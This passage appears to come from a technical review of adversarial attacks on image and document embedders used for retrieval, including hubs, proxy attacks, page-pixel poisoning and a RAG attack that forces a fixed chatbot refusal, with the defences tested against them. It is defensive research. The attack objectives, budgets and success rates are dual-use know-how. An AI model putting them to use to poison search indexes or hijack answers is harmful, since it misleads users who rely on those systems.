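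In search, the order was reversed, and the direct attack outperformed CrossFire. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested both attacks at 8/255 on text queries that the attacker hadn't seen, in *Improving Generalizability and Undetectability for Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Pre-trained Models*. The direct attack's image ranked first for 46.5% of the queries on average, while CrossFire's ranked first for none.

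Dou and colleagues' measurements suggest why. In ImageBind, a real photograph of a tiger had a cosine similarity of 0.67 with the generated tiger picture but only 0.29 with the text "A huge tiger". A CrossFire image imitates a picture of a tiger, so it matches the text only about as well as the real tiger photographs in the collection do. The direct attack can match the text much more closely. BindDiffusion, however, uses a generator made for CLIP embeddings, which probably works better when the embedding resembles that of an ordinary picture.

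### One image that ranks first for most captions

In high-dimensional spaces, some points happen to lie unusually close to many others. Researchers call them hubs, and in a search system they appear in the results for queries they have nothing to do with. Zhang, Suya and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*, created such hubs on purpose. They took 100 random captions as sample queries, scaled each embedding to length 1 and averaged them:

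$$c=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\frac{g(q)}{\lVert g(q)\rVert}$$

They then used PGD to maximise the cosine between the altered image and *c*. This is equivalent to maximising the average cosine with the 100 captions, since for an image embedding *v* of length 1

$$\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\cos(v,g(q))=v\cdot c=\lVert c\rVert\cos(v,c)$$

and the length of *c* is fixed. The attacker therefore needs to work towards only one vector, however many queries there are.

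The test collection was 5,000 photographs from COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes, with 25,000 captions as queries. With a perturbation budget of 16/255 and 1,000 optimization steps, one altered image ranked first in ImageBind for 21,136 captions. The unaltered photograph that ranked first most often did so for 102. The altered image succeeded because its average similarity to the captions was 0.39, compared with 0.31 for the captions' own photographs.

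The averages over 100 such images were:

| Encoder | Right image first, before the attack | Right image first, after | Altered image first | Altered image in top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageBind | 48.4% | 10.9% | 85.1% | 99.0% |
| OpenCLIP, transformer version | 48.5% | 11.3% | 84.4% | 98.9% |
| OpenCLIP, ResNet-50 version | 28.3% | 1.4% | 97.6% | 99.7% |
| AudioCLIP | 18.8% | 8.8% | 62.0% | 87.5% |

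OpenCLIP is an open reimplementation of CLIP, available with a transformer or an older convolutional network (ResNet-50) as the image encoder. In the two OpenCLIP rows, the worse retriever was easier to attack. AudioCLIP, however, was the worst at finding the right photograph and also the hardest to attack, so clean recall alone can't predict vulnerability. This result may be weak evidence about AudioCLIP's design, because Zhang, Suya and colleagues used a partly trained version and their results with it varied widely from one altered image to another.

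The attack usually moved the correct photograph down one place in the results. In ImageBind, the photograph was still in the top ten for 79.8% of captions, compared with 81.0% before. The attack therefore does the most damage when a system shows or uses only the first result.

Halving the budget from 16/255 to 8/255 lowered the share of captions for which the altered image ranked first in ImageBind from 85.1% to 62.8%. Raising it from 16/255 to 64/255 increased the share only to 91.5%. Using more than 100 sample captions made little difference. The samples' similarity to the real queries mattered more. Images built from video captions ranked first for 35.8% of COCO captions, while those built from captions of sounds ranked first for 10.6% and those built from a dataset of bird species for 4.8%. An attacker who knows little about what people search for is therefore much less dangerous.

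The attack was also far weaker when the query was an image. In a collection of 200 bird photographs, the altered image ranked first for only 5.5% of queries in ImageBind, though it reached the top ten for 87.7%. The top-ten figure is less alarming than it would be in a larger collection, because ten places are 5% of this one.

The hubs also worked on closely related encoders whose weights the attacker didn't have.

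### Hubs for one topic, and a defence that misses them

An image that appears in almost every search is easy to notice, so Zhang, Suya and colleagues also built hubs for a single topic, using only the captions on that topic to compute the mean embedding. They defined topics either by 100 words chosen from the captions or by grouping all 25,000 captions into 1,000 clusters by the similarity of their embeddings.

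A hub for a word ranked first for 28.6% of the captions containing that word and in the top ten for 61.7%, but it reached the top ten for only 0.7% of the full set of captions. A hub for a cluster ranked first for every caption in the cluster, but also for 8.6% of the full set. Captions that share a word can describe very different scenes, so their embeddings are more spread out than those in a cluster. The tests on targeted captions used the same captions as the attack, so the 100% rate doesn't measure how well a hub would work on new queries about the same topic.

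Search engineers already have ways to reduce natural hubs. Querybank normalisation, or QB-Norm, keeps a bank *B* of typical queries and penalises images that match many of them. If the best match for a new query is also a top result for some query in the bank, the system replaces each image's score *S* with

$$\frac{e^{\beta S(q,x)}}{\sum_{b\in B}e^{\beta S(b,x)}}$$

where β controls the strength of the penalty. The following invented example uses a bank of 1,000 queries and β = 20. Each image has a cosine of 0.01 with the bank queries that it doesn't match.

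| Image | Bank queries it matches | Cosine with the new query | Score after normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hub for all queries | 1,000, at 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.001 |
| Hub for one topic | 1, at 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| Right image | 1, at 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.29 |

QB-Norm removes the general hub because the hub's denominator is huge. The topic hub matches no more bank queries than the correct image does, so it still ranks above that image. Adding more bank queries on the same topic would lower the topic hub's score, but the operator can't know which topic an attacker will choose.

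QB-Norm cut the share of captions for which the general hub ranked first from 85.1% to 0%, and restored the right photograph to first place for 49.7% of captions. Hubs for a word still ranked first for 22.9% of their captions, down from 28.6%, and hubs for a cluster still ranked first for 95.3% of theirs. QB-Norm even made the cluster hubs harder to notice, because they ranked first for 0.1% of all captions, down from 8.6%.

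These figures assume that the operator recalculates the penalties whenever someone adds an image, which takes a lot of computation in a large collection. If the operator recalculates them only occasionally, a new hub has no penalty until the next update. With a faster variant of the defence, the general hub reached the top ten for 45.2% of captions, compared with 12.2% with the full version. The attacker hadn't adapted the hub to either defence.

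### Matching descriptions the attacker has not seen

An attacker may know that people will search for elephants but not how they will phrase it. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues give the example of an image built to match "A photo of an elephant", which ranked first for that query but far lower for "A walking elephant". Their Proxy Targeted Attack replaces the single target with a set of sample texts on the topic, called proxies. It also uses sample photographs of the topic, to keep the altered image's embedding from standing out among real images. The loss is

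$$L(x')=1-\frac{1}{N_T}\sum_{j=1}^{N_T}\cos\big(f(x'),g(y_j)\big)+\frac{\alpha}{N_S}\sum_{i=1}^{N_S}\big\lVert f(x')-f(x_i)\big\rVert$$

where the $y_j$ are the sample texts, the $x_i$ are the sample photographs, and α sets how much weight the attacker gives to avoiding detection. For search, they used 50 texts and 20 photographs, with 100 PGD steps and a budget of 8/255.

In the tests without a detector, α was zero, so the loss depended only on the average cosine with the sample texts. This is the same objective as for a topic hub. The tests therefore show how well that objective works on new queries about the topic, which the hub experiments did not measure. The table gives the share of those queries for which an altered image ranked first.

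| Encoder | Dataset | One target text | Proxy attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageBind | XmediaNet | 77.1% | 95.4% |
| LanguageBind | XmediaNet | 85.8% | 96.8% |
| One-PEACE | XmediaNet | 56.8% | 85.1% |
| ImageBind | COCO | 20.3% | 71.3% |
| LanguageBind | COCO | 29.4% | 87.1% |
| One-PEACE | COCO | 9.6% | 30.7% |

LanguageBind resembles ImageBind but aligns the other kinds of input to text instead of images. *RLBind* (2025) also reports that LanguageBind's performance collapses under attack. The XmediaNet queries each concern a single category, such as airplanes or bears, while the COCO topics combine everyday objects, such as a person and a boat. The COCO captions vary more, which explains why a single target text did so badly on COCO and the proxies helped so much.

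One-PEACE was the most resistant encoder on both datasets, by a large margin on COCO. Its clean recall at 1 on COCO was 37.5%, close to the 41.0% for ImageBind and 39.6% for LanguageBind, so poor retrieval can't explain the gap. One-PEACE processes images, text and sound partly with shared weights, while the other two use separate encoders. This difference could explain its resistance, but the COCO test covered only four topics, and 100 attack steps may have been too few for this model.

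Avoiding detection has a cost. Suppose a detector rejects any embedding whose average squared distance from real images of the topic is greater than a limit β (unrelated to the β in QB-Norm). Let $\mu_S$ and $\mu_T$ be the average embeddings of the topic's images and texts, and $\sigma_S$ and $\sigma_T$ the average squared distances of the images and texts from those averages. The smallest average squared distance to the texts that an undetected embedding can reach is

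$$\Big(\max\big\{\lVert\mu_T-\mu_S\rVert-\sqrt{\beta-\sigma_S},\,0\big\}\Big)^2+\sigma_T$$

This follows because the average squared distance from a point to a set equals the squared distance to the set's mean plus the set's spread. The detector therefore confines the attacker's embedding to a ball of radius $\sqrt{\beta-\sigma_S}$ around $\mu_S$, and the best embedding is the point of that ball nearest to $\mu_T$. The further apart an encoder places images and texts, the further the attacker's embedding must stay from $\mu_T$. The result concerns only embeddings, and PGD may not find an image that produces the best one.

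Anomaly detection reduced the success rate of the proxy attack much less than that of the attack with one target text. Averaged over the six tests, the proxy attack's success rate fell from 77.7% to 61.8%, while the single-text attack's fell from 46.5% to 14.8%. Against DiffPure, a defence that uses a diffusion model to clean images before they reach the encoder, the proxy attack still succeeded for 72.0% of queries on XmediaNet with LanguageBind, compared with 9.8% for the single-text attack.

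### Attacking attention instead of the embedding

An attacker may only want to make the right images impossible to find. Silva, Becattini and Seidenari (2025), in *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks*, do this without choosing any target text. In a transformer, attention weights determine how much each image patch draws on every other patch. One of their losses reduces the overlap between the attention weights for the altered image and those for the original, in the encoder's last layer:

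$$L_{\text{att}}=\sum_{h}\frac{1}{(N-1)^2}\sum_{r,c}A_{h,r,c}\,A'_{h,r,c}$$

Here *A* and *A′* are the weights before and after the change, *h* runs over the attention heads, and *r* and *c* run over the *N* − 1 patches. Patches that mattered most in the original image lose weight to ones that mattered little. A second loss pushes the final embedding away from its original position. (Their printed formula for combining the losses would pull the embedding back instead, so their code presumably reverses a sign.)

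They altered every image in the collection by up to 2/255, using 250 steps, and counted the captions for which CLIP didn't return the right image. For comparison, they also tested a version of BLIP-2, a VLM, that has a CLIP image encoder. They allowed changes of up to 8/255 and used the CIDEr score to measure how closely its captions matched human ones.

| Loss | Right image not first, COCO | Right image not in top ten, COCO | BLIP-2 caption score (1.29 without attack) |
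|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 95.4% | 87.3% | 0.08 |
| Embedding | 99.4% | 98.2% | 0.19 |
| Both | 99.4% | 98.1% | 0.07 |

For search, attacking attention was less effective than moving the embedding, and combining the two gained almost nothing. The search figures also include captions for which CLIP would have missed the right image even without an attack. These rates can't be compared directly with those for hubs, because altering the whole collection requires far more control over it than planting a single hub.

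On BLIP-2, the attention loss did more damage. BLIP-2's language model depends on information from individual patches, whereas CLIP's search score uses a single vector for the whole image. An attack designed for CLIP's final embedding may therefore be a poor choice against an embedder built from a VLM.

### Damage that passes from the image encoder to a language model

*Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, by Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues, provides evidence more relevant to the newer embedders. Their attack used PGD to make the model's internal features for an image as different as possible from the original ones, changing pixels by an average of about 2.5 levels out of 255. It reduced CLIP's zero-shot accuracy on a version of ImageNet from 55.95% to 0.03%.

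The same attack also worked on PaliGemma, the VLM from which ColPali was built, using only its SigLIP image encoder. The CIDEr score for captions fell from 131.4 to 16.4 (on a scale 100 times that of the BLIP-2 scores above). Accuracy on yes-or-no questions fell less, from 95.9% to 76.0%. The language model therefore doesn't neutralise an attack on the encoder, at least when it generates text.

Steering an image to a chosen query is harder than disturbing its features in any direction, and ColPali's further training may have changed how it responds. None of these studies ran a targeted search attack on an embedder built from a VLM. They show that CLIP and its relatives are easy to steer with white-box access, but the cause could be contrastive training, the use of a single vector, or a weakness that newer embedders share. Finding out which requires attacking the newer models, preferably with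 the same images, queries and budget used for CLIP.

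## Attacks on document embedders

Zhuang and colleagues provide the main evidence on whether an attacker can steer a document embedder's search results. They attacked two models built from VLMs. The first was a version of DSE that uses one vector per page and is based on the two-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL instead of the original Phi-3-vision. The second was ColPali, which uses about a thousand vectors per page. They didn't test CLIP, so their results show how vulnerable the newer models are but not whether CLIP is more vulnerable.

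### Three ways to alter a page

All three attacks start from a screenshot of an unrelated page and change it step by step to raise its similarity to a set of target queries.

An attacker can change the page's own pixels. As in PGD, each step moves the pixel values up or down according to the sign of the slope. The only limit is that values must stay between 0 and 255. The step size starts at 1 and shrinks over 3,000 steps. If a step of 1 means one level of brightness, a value could move by about 1,500 levels in total, enough to turn black into white. To alter the page less, the attacker can change only the values with the largest slopes at each step, for example the top 1%. This doesn't cap the total number of pixels that change, because each step may select different ones.

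**Adding learned noise.** The attacker optimises a separate layer of noise and adds it to the page. The gradients are the same as in the first method, so the two methods should differ only in how they clip values. The paper's formula clips the noise instead of the finished page. The resulting page looks blurry, and Zhuang and colleagues suggest that users might think it hasn't finished loading.

An attacker can shrink the page, put a white margin around it and alter only the margin. The original content stays readable, but a wide margin full of coloured noise is easy to notice.

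One altered page took about ten minutes to make for DSE and twenty for ColPali, on a single H100 graphics processor.

### Queries the attacker knows

Someone selling a cheap phone may care about only a few searches, such as "best budget smartphone". To simulate this, Zhuang and colleagues took ten questions from Wiki-SS-NQ, a collection of about 1.2 million Wikipedia page screenshots with real questions from Google users. They used ChatGPT to write nine similar questions for each, making ten groups of ten. They chose the 100 pages that DSE ranked lowest across the test questions as starting points.

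The altered page ranked first for every query in its group with all three methods, all 100 starting pages and both models. These attacks used every slope, or a margin of 20%, so they show what is possible when the attacker doesn't mind visible damage.

Much smaller changes were nearly as effective. Using only the largest 0.5% to 1% of gradient values at each step, or a margin of 3%, was enough to put the page in the top five for every query. ColPali needed smaller changes than DSE, perhaps because ten similar questions share most of their words and different patches can match different words. This finding comes from a single starting page, Donald Trump's Wikipedia entry. The main test couldn't have shown whether the choice of page matters, because every attack in it succeeded.

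### New queries from the same source

For their universal attack, Zhuang and colleagues optimised each page on about 30,000 training questions and tested it on 3,610 others. The table gives the share of test questions for which one altered page reached each part of the results, averaged over the 100 starting pages.

| Embedder | What the attacker changed | First place | Top 5 | Top 10 | Top 100 |
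|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSE | page pixels | 11.8% | 32.4% | 41.9% | 70.0% |
| DSE | added noise | 11.4% | 31.9% | 41.0% | 69.0% |
| DSE | margin (20%) | 10.8% | 30.9% | 40.0% | 68.0% |
| ColPali | page pixels | 10.3% | 20.5% | 26.4% | 52.0% |
| ColPali | added noise | 2.1% | 5.9% | 8.9% | 27.9% |
| ColPali | margin (20%) | 2.7% | 6.8% | 9.9% | 28.3% |

The most effective attack put one page in the top ten results for 41.9% of new questions with DSE and 26.4% with ColPali. ColPali's advantage shrinks to 1.5 points for first place, so a chatbot that reads only the first result would be about equally exposed with either model.

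On DSE, the three methods gave almost the same results, and the starting page hardly mattered (the standard deviation for the top ten was between 0.1 and 0.7 points, depending on the method). This suggests that all three came close to the best a single vector can do when it has to match thousands of different questions. On ColPali, changing the pixels directly worked three times as well as adding noise, although both methods can alter the whole page. The attack therefore seems to be at least partly responsible for the limit on ColPali, and a better one might raise the 26.4%. Longer runs or several random starting points would help settle this, but Zhuang and colleagues report neither.

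Small changes to a page worked for known queries, but no method was very effective on new queries when the attacker used only a small share of the gradients or kept the changes within a tight limit. An attacker who wants a page to appear in all searches must therefore damage it visibly. Visible damage matters less if the attacker only wants to make the search engine useless.

DSE's 41.9% is not directly comparable with the result for the adversarial hubs for CLIP-type encoders, which reached the top ten for about 99% of captions. The hubs competed with only 5,000 photographs, while the altered DSE page competed with 1.2 million pages. In a random sample of 5,000 of those pages, a page that ranks 100th in the full collection would have on average only 0.4 pages ahead of it. The altered page ranked 100th or better for 70.0% of questions, so its top-ten rate in a collection of that size would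 probably be at least 70%. That is still below 99%, but the hubs had a budget of 16/255 and matched captions instead of questions, so the two results don't show which kind of model is more robust.

Zhuang and colleagues also planted 10 or 100 pages at once. They grouped the training questions by the similarity of their DSE embeddings and built one page for each group. The attacks succeeded more often against both models with all methods, as expected, since each page had fewer kinds of question to match. Grouping by DSE's embeddings may have favoured the attack on DSE.

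### Queries from other fields

In the hardest test, the attacker knew neither the questions nor the collection. Zhuang and colleagues built pages from the Wikipedia questions as before, then planted them in the ViDoRe benchmark's ten datasets. The table shows how often an altered page reached the top five when the attacker changed its pixels directly.

| Dataset | DSE, 1 page | ColPali, 1 page | DSE, 100 pages | ColPali, 100 pages |
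|---|---|---|---|---|
| DocVQA (scanned documents) | 69.2% | 20.2% | 89.4% | 52.3% |
| InfoVQA (infographics) | 52.8% | 36.6% | 85.2% | 68.8% |
| ArxivQA (scientific figures) | 2.6% | 6.6% | 13.2% | 25.0% |
| TabFQuAD (French tables) | 2.5% | 15.4% | 27.9% | 39.6% |
| TAT-DQA (financial reports) | 0.1% | 0.6% | 2.8% | 1.9% |
| Shift Project (French reports) | 1.0% | 0.0% | 7.0% | 1.0% |
| Artificial intelligence | 4.0% | 12.0% | 54.0% | 30.0% |
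| Energy | 6.0% | 12.0% | 38.0% | 38.0% |
| Government | 7.0% | 5.0% | 42.0% | 29.0% |
| Healthcare | 3.0% | 5.0% | 42.0% | 29.0% |
| Average | 14.8% | 11.3% | 40.1% | 31.5% |

The attack transferred well to two datasets but poorly to most of the others, even though these collections are far smaller than the Wikipedia one and should be easier to attack. Knowing what people search for therefore seems to matter a great deal, as it did for the hubs.

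ColPali again looks more robust than DSE on average, but the results don't support a firm ranking, because all the figures are based on one starting page and several of the differences are only a few points. With one planted page, ColPali was more vulnerable on six of the ten datasets, and DSE's average is higher only because of DocVQA and InfoVQA. Without those two, the averages are 3.3% for DSE and 7.1% for ColPali. With 100 planted pages, DSE was more vulnerable on seven datasets.

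Zhuang and colleagues attribute the failures on TAT-DQA and Shift Project to the datasets' distance from English Wikipedia, and note that Shift Project is in French. Language can't be the whole explanation, because TabFQuAD is also in French and TAT-DQA is in English. Search quality also explains only part of the pattern. In Qiao and colleagues' tests, an unattacked DSE model based on Qwen2-VL scored lowest on DocVQA (56.0), where the attack worked best, and second lowest on TAT-DQA (69.1), where the attack almost never worked. Pages of financial reports resemble each other, so an altered page may have to outrank many high-scoring pages, even if few of them answer the question.

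### Whether text-only retrievers are safer

Zhuang and colleagues state in their abstract that these success rates are well above those of equivalent attacks on text-only retrievers. They report no experiments on such retrievers, so the claim depends on earlier work. The closest match is *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages* (2023), in which Zhong, Huang and colleagues also used questions from Google users and planted 50-token passages among 2.6 million others.

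Unlike a pixel, a word can't be changed slightly, so Zhong and colleagues used HotFlip. This method picks a position in the passage and uses the gradient to estimate which replacement token would raise the similarity most. They repeated this for 5,000 steps, then counted the new questions for which at least one planted passage reached the top 20.

| Text retriever | 1 passage | 50 passages |
|---|---|---|
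| Contriever | 84.2% | 99.4% |
| Contriever, fine-tuned for search | 0.5% | 80.9% |
| ANCE | 1.0% | 34.3% |
| DPR, trained on several datasets | 0.0% | 28.3% |
| DPR, trained on these questions | 0.0% | 18.8% |
| ColBERT (multi-vector) | 0.1% | 11.5% |

With one planted item, DSE and ColPali did far worse than five of these six retrievers, even though the rates for DSE and ColPali count only the top ten results. The exception is Contriever, where one planted passage reached the top 20 more often than one altered page reached even the top 100 in DSE. Fine-tuning Contriever on search data cut its rate from 84.2% to 0.5%, so a retriever's training can matter far more than whether it reads text or images. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers*, a 2026 study of newer text retrievers, also reports large differences between models under this kind of attack.

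The low attack success rates for text are also weaker evidence of robustness than they look. HotFlip searches combinations of whole tokens using approximate estimates of each swap's effect, so it may miss passages that would have worked. Against ColBERT, the text retriever whose scoring rule ColPali adopted, lengthening the 50 passages from 50 to 250 tokens raised success from 11.5% to 20.1%. Pixel attacks can follow the gradient in small steps, which may well make systems that read images easier to attack, but a fair test would compare the same pages as text and as screenshots.

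### Limits of the comparison between DSE and ColPali

Zhuang and colleagues credit ColPali's lower success rates on new questions to its more complex retrieval mechanism, but their experiment can't separate that from other differences between ColPali and DSE. ColPali starts from PaliGemma and DSE from Qwen2-VL, and the two models also differ in their training data and in how they process images. The study also doesn't report search scores for the unattacked models on the Wikipedia collection, so it is unclear how much competition the altered page faced from other pages in each model.

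A more useful pair for comparing single-vector and multi-vector models might be DSE on Qwen2-VL and ColQwen2, which applies ColPali's recipe to the same VLM. The two search almost equally well, so neither the starting model nor search quality would explain much of a difference in robustness, though their training data would still differ. Neither study attacked this pair or the matched models that Qiao and colleagues trained, which differ too much in search quality for a fair test.

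The study also set no limit on how far a single pixel could change, even in the attacks on known queries that used few gradients. ColPali largely resisted Shereen and colleagues' universal attack at 8/255, so its 26.4% here may depend on changes that anyone looking at the page would notice. The study shows that some image can mislead these models, and that for known queries the image can stay readable, but it doesn't show that an almost invisible change is enough.

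### Attacks published in 2026

No study from 2026 appears to have tested a newer document embedder, such as ColQwen2 or EVIE, against pixel attacks on its rankings without also testing CLIP. *FAIRP* (Ju, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares its attack with five earlier ones, of which only the one by Shereen and colleagues concerns document pages. The list omits work by Zhuang and colleagues, but it suggests that there is little research on attacks of this kind.

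Ju and colleagues attacked CLIP, SigLIP and UniIR, a retriever built on CLIP. Their search system writes a caption for every new image and ranks records by image and caption together. The attacker controls only the pixels, so the caption still correctly describes an irrelevant picture and lowers the score. To compensate, the attack raises the image's similarity to the query a fixed margin above the best score in the unaltered collection. With three planted images per query among 481,782 records, the attack turned an average of 77.6% of correct chatbot answers into wrong ones. The average was 51.6% when the images had to work for a whole category of queries. A system that stores text alongside its page images might therefore still be vulnerable to attack through the pixels, but nobody seems to have tried this with a document embedder.

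The attack in the recent paper *Vis-Poison* changes what a picture visibly shows instead of adding small perturbations. *RobustVisRAG* (2026) studies ordinary damage to document images and finds that current systems perform worse under real-world conditions. This is weak evidence about deliberate attacks, because accidental damage doesn't push the embedding towards a chosen query.

*Inverting Multi-Vector Visual Document Indices* (2026) reconstructs pages from their stored vectors, including those produced by ColQwen3.5-4.5B. The attack threatens privacy rather than rankings, but its first step, identifying which of 13 public embedders produced the vectors, could also help someone who wants to plant a page. If they obtained part of an index, they could identify the model and download its weights for a white-box attack.

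## The same attack run on CLIP, GME and ColPali

In the most direct comparison of CLIP with newer embedders, Shereen and colleagues ran the same white-box attack on CLIP, GME and ColPali, using the same document pages, queries and perturbation budget. On the main dataset, an image built to match every query ranked first almost every time with CLIP and never with GME or ColPali. GME and ColPali were much easier to fool when the attacker targeted a single query, and on the second dataset they did no better than CLIP.

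The results below come from the version that Shereen and colleagues published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026, except those attributed to the 2025 version, which differs on some points that matter here.

### Design of the experiment

The planted image has to rank first and then make the VLM that writes the chatbot's answer give the reply the attacker wants. The loss combines the two goals:

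$$L=\lambda_R L_R+\lambda_G L_G,\qquad L_G=\sum_{q\in Q}\text{CE}\big(G(q,\,I_{k-1}\cup\{x'\}),\,a^*_q\big)$$

$L_R$ is the retrieval loss given earlier, which rewards similarity to the targeted queries and penalises similarity to the others. In $L_G$, the answering model *G* receives the query, the altered image *x′* and *k* − 1 other pages drawn at random. CE is the cross-entropy, which falls as the model assigns a higher probability to each word of the desired answer $a^*_q$. The weights are $\lambda_R=2$ and $\lambda_G=1$.

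A targeted attack has four aims. The image should appear for the targeted queries but not for others, and the targeted queries should get false answers while the others still get correct ones. A universal attack targets every query, so it has only two aims, which are that the image always appears and the answer is always "I will not reply to you!"

Shereen and colleagues attacked the large version of CLIP (0.4 billion parameters), GME (2.2 billion) and ColPali (3 billion). They paired each with three answering models (SmolVLM, Qwen2.5-VL-3B and InternVL3-2B) and built separate adversarial images for each pair. Each attack used the 250 steps, 8/255 budget and five starting pages mentioned earlier, and none of those pages answers any of the queries. The ranges in the tables below cover the three answering models.

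Both datasets come from the ViDoRe benchmark. The main one has 100 questions about artificial intelligence and 1,000 pages, with exactly one relevant page per question. The other has 52 questions and 1,538 pages from restaurant companies' environmental and social reports, with an average of 2.5 relevant pages per question. The universal attack is tested on a held-out fifth of the questions, 20 from the main dataset and 11 from the other.

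### The difference grows with the number of queries

This table shows how often the altered image ranked first on the main dataset.

| Queries targeted | CLIP | GME | ColPali |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 100% | 60–80% | 40–60% |
| Five related queries | 80–88% | 20–24% | 12–20% |
| All | 90–98% | 0% | 0% |

The attack's success rate is 20 to 40 points higher against CLIP than against GME when the image has to match one query, and at least 90 points higher when it has to match all queries. So GME and ColPali resist a single image that has to match many queries, but they can't be immune to small pixel changes in general.

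The attack on CLIP succeeded slightly less often with five target queries than with all queries, which seems odd if more targets make an attack harder. This may be because the targeted attack's loss penalises matching other queries, and in CLIP an image that matches five queries will probably match many others too. The difference could also be chance, since the five-query rates come from only 25 results each (five queries and five starting pages).

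The penalty makes the five-query test hard to interpret for the other models as well. As printed, the retrieval loss weights every query equally, so five targets compete with dozens of queries that push the image away, though the code may balance the two groups. An attacker who didn't mind the image appearing in other searches could drop the penalty and might do better than 12% to 24% against GME and ColPali.

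The five-query attack is tested on the queries used to build its image, while the universal attack is tested on new questions. The recall figures in the earlier version suggest that a failure to generalise to new questions does not explain the universal attack's weak effect on GME and ColPali. After that attack, recall at 1 fell from 0.21 to 0.01 or 0.02 in CLIP, stayed at 0.58 in GME, and fell by at most 0.01 from 0.66 in ColPali. These figures must cover all 100 questions, because a recall of 0.21 is impossible with 20 questions and one right page each. The attacker had used 80 of the 100 questions to build the image, yet the image displaced almost none of the right pages in GME and ColPali.

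### Reworded questions and the second dataset

Shereen and colleagues also had a language model reword the questions after building the images. The next table gives the results of the universal attack on the reworded questions and on the second dataset.

| Test | CLIP | GME | ColPali |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main dataset, reworded: first place | 93–96% | 0% | 0% |
| Main dataset, reworded: top five | 100% | 17–20% | 4–8% |
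| Second dataset: first place | 71–73% | 0% | 4–5% |
| Second dataset: top five | 96–98% | 9–13% | 5–7% |

The large difference between CLIP and the newer models holds in every row, but the order of GME and ColPali is less clear. On the second dataset, the image ranked first slightly more often with ColPali but reached the top five more often with GME. ColPali's first-place rate amounts to two or three results out of 55, from 11 test questions and five starting pages.

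The top-five figures matter for a chatbot that reads several pages before it answers. In a test from the earlier version with CLIP and SmolVLM, where the chatbot read five pages, an image built for five pages controlled the answer every time, while one built for a single page never did. Judging by the table, such a five-page image would be among the pages retrieved with GME for roughly one question in five or ten, so a chatbot that reads five pages is only partly protected when the image ranks below first place.

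When the attacker targeted one query on the second dataset, the image ranked first in all three models from all five starting pages. The newer models therefore did better against one-query attacks on only one of the two datasets. Search quality may contribute, since clean recall at 1 is lower on the second dataset, at 0.46 for GME and 0.48 for ColPali. The chosen question may also have been an easy one. The earlier version always targeted the first question in the dataset, and if the 2026 version did the same, each one-query result is weak evidence about other questions.

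Rewording the targeted question had no effect on CLIP, where the image still ranked first every time. In GME it ranked first in 80% of runs, the top of the range for the original wording. In ColPali the rate fell from 40–60% to 20%. The drop would make sense if the image had matched particular words, since MaxSim scores each query token separately, but one run out of five is weak evidence for this.

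### What changed between the versions

The earlier version describes a weaker experiment in some respects, but its targeted attacks on the newer models worked better.

| | 2025 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Starting pages per dataset | 1 | 5 |
| Steps | 500 | 250 |
| Similarity in the retrieval loss | cosine for all models | each model's own score |
| First place, one query: CLIP / GME / ColPali | 100% / 100% / 100% | 100% / 60–80% / 40–60% |
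| First place, five queries: CLIP / GME / ColPali | 100% / 60% / 100% | 80–88% / 20–24% / 12–20% |
| First place, all queries: CLIP / GME / ColPali | 100% / 0% / 0% | 90–98% / 0% / 0% |

The 2025 version also has a test with two queries, each with its own false answer. The image ranked first for both queries in CLIP and ColPali, and for one in GME.

Chance could explain the change in GME's one-query result. The earlier version ran the attack twice, once for each of its two answering models, and it succeeded both times. An attack with a true success rate of 70% would do that about half the time. Chance is unlikely to explain ColPali's five-query result, because an attack that usually succeeds for fewer than one query in five would rarely succeed for all five at once, even though the queries are similar.

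The number of steps may partly explain this, and so may the loss. A cosine compares two vectors, and the paper doesn't explain how it applies to ColPali's thousand or so vectors, but one way would be to average them first. An average has a gradient through every page vector, which would avoid the stalling that MaxSim can cause. The newer attack's loss is closer to what the retriever computes, but if the attack stalled, that loss is worse for finding adversarial images. Running both losses from the same starting pages, with the same number of steps, would show whether it stalled.

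The earlier results show that an attacker can make ColPali rank an image first for five related queries, even though a later attack usually fails. The 2026 figures of 12% to 20% are best read as the success rate of that particular attack, and they probably overstate how much more robust ColPali is than CLIP against an attacker with a narrow goal.

The universal result is much more stable. Doubling the number of steps and changing the loss still produced no first-place rankings for GME or ColPali. The earlier attack's top-five rate was 25% to 35% for GME and 10% for ColPali, somewhat higher than the newer attack's rate on reworded questions. Comparing the two attacks is a rough version of the standard check that doubling the steps shouldn't change the result much. It doesn't rule out a better attack, because both use PGD with much the same combination of goals.

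### Sampling error

The universal comparison has few test questions, but the difference is too large to be explained by the small sample. An image that ranks first for 18 of 20 questions has a 95% interval of 68% to 99% for its true rate. For an image that ranks first for none of 20, the upper limit is 17%, as calculated earlier. On the second dataset, CLIP's 8 out of 11 gives an interval of 39% to 94%, while GME's 0 out of 11 gives an upper limit of 28%. The intervals don't overlap on either dataset, though they describe questions like these and not searches in general.

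The same calculation leaves much more uncertainty in the one-query comparison. Five successes in five runs, as with CLIP, are compatible with any success rate above 48%. Two in five, the lowest result for ColPali, are compatible with any rate from 5% to 85%. Both intervals account only for variation in the choice of starting page.

### Search quality and CLIP's training

CLIP may be easier to attack partly because it is worse at finding pages. OpenAI didn't train it for documents, and this version shrinks each page to 224 × 224 pixels, which makes most body text unreadable.

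The recall figures are partial evidence that the attack works about as well on questions that CLIP answers correctly as on the others. In the earlier version, CLIP ranked the right page first for 21 of the 100 questions before the attack and for one or two afterwards, so the planted image displaced 19 or 20 of the 21 right pages. In the 2026 version, which reworded the questions, recall fell from 0.17 to 0.01 or 0.02.

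Search quality may still matter, because the right page can rank first by a much smaller margin in CLIP than in GME or ColPali. The questions that the newer models get wrong offer one check. Clean recall at 1 is 0.58 for GME and 0.67 for ColPali, so each should miss about seven or eight of the 20 test questions. The altered image ranked first for none of these. But a wrong page can also have a high score, and seven or eight questions are very few.

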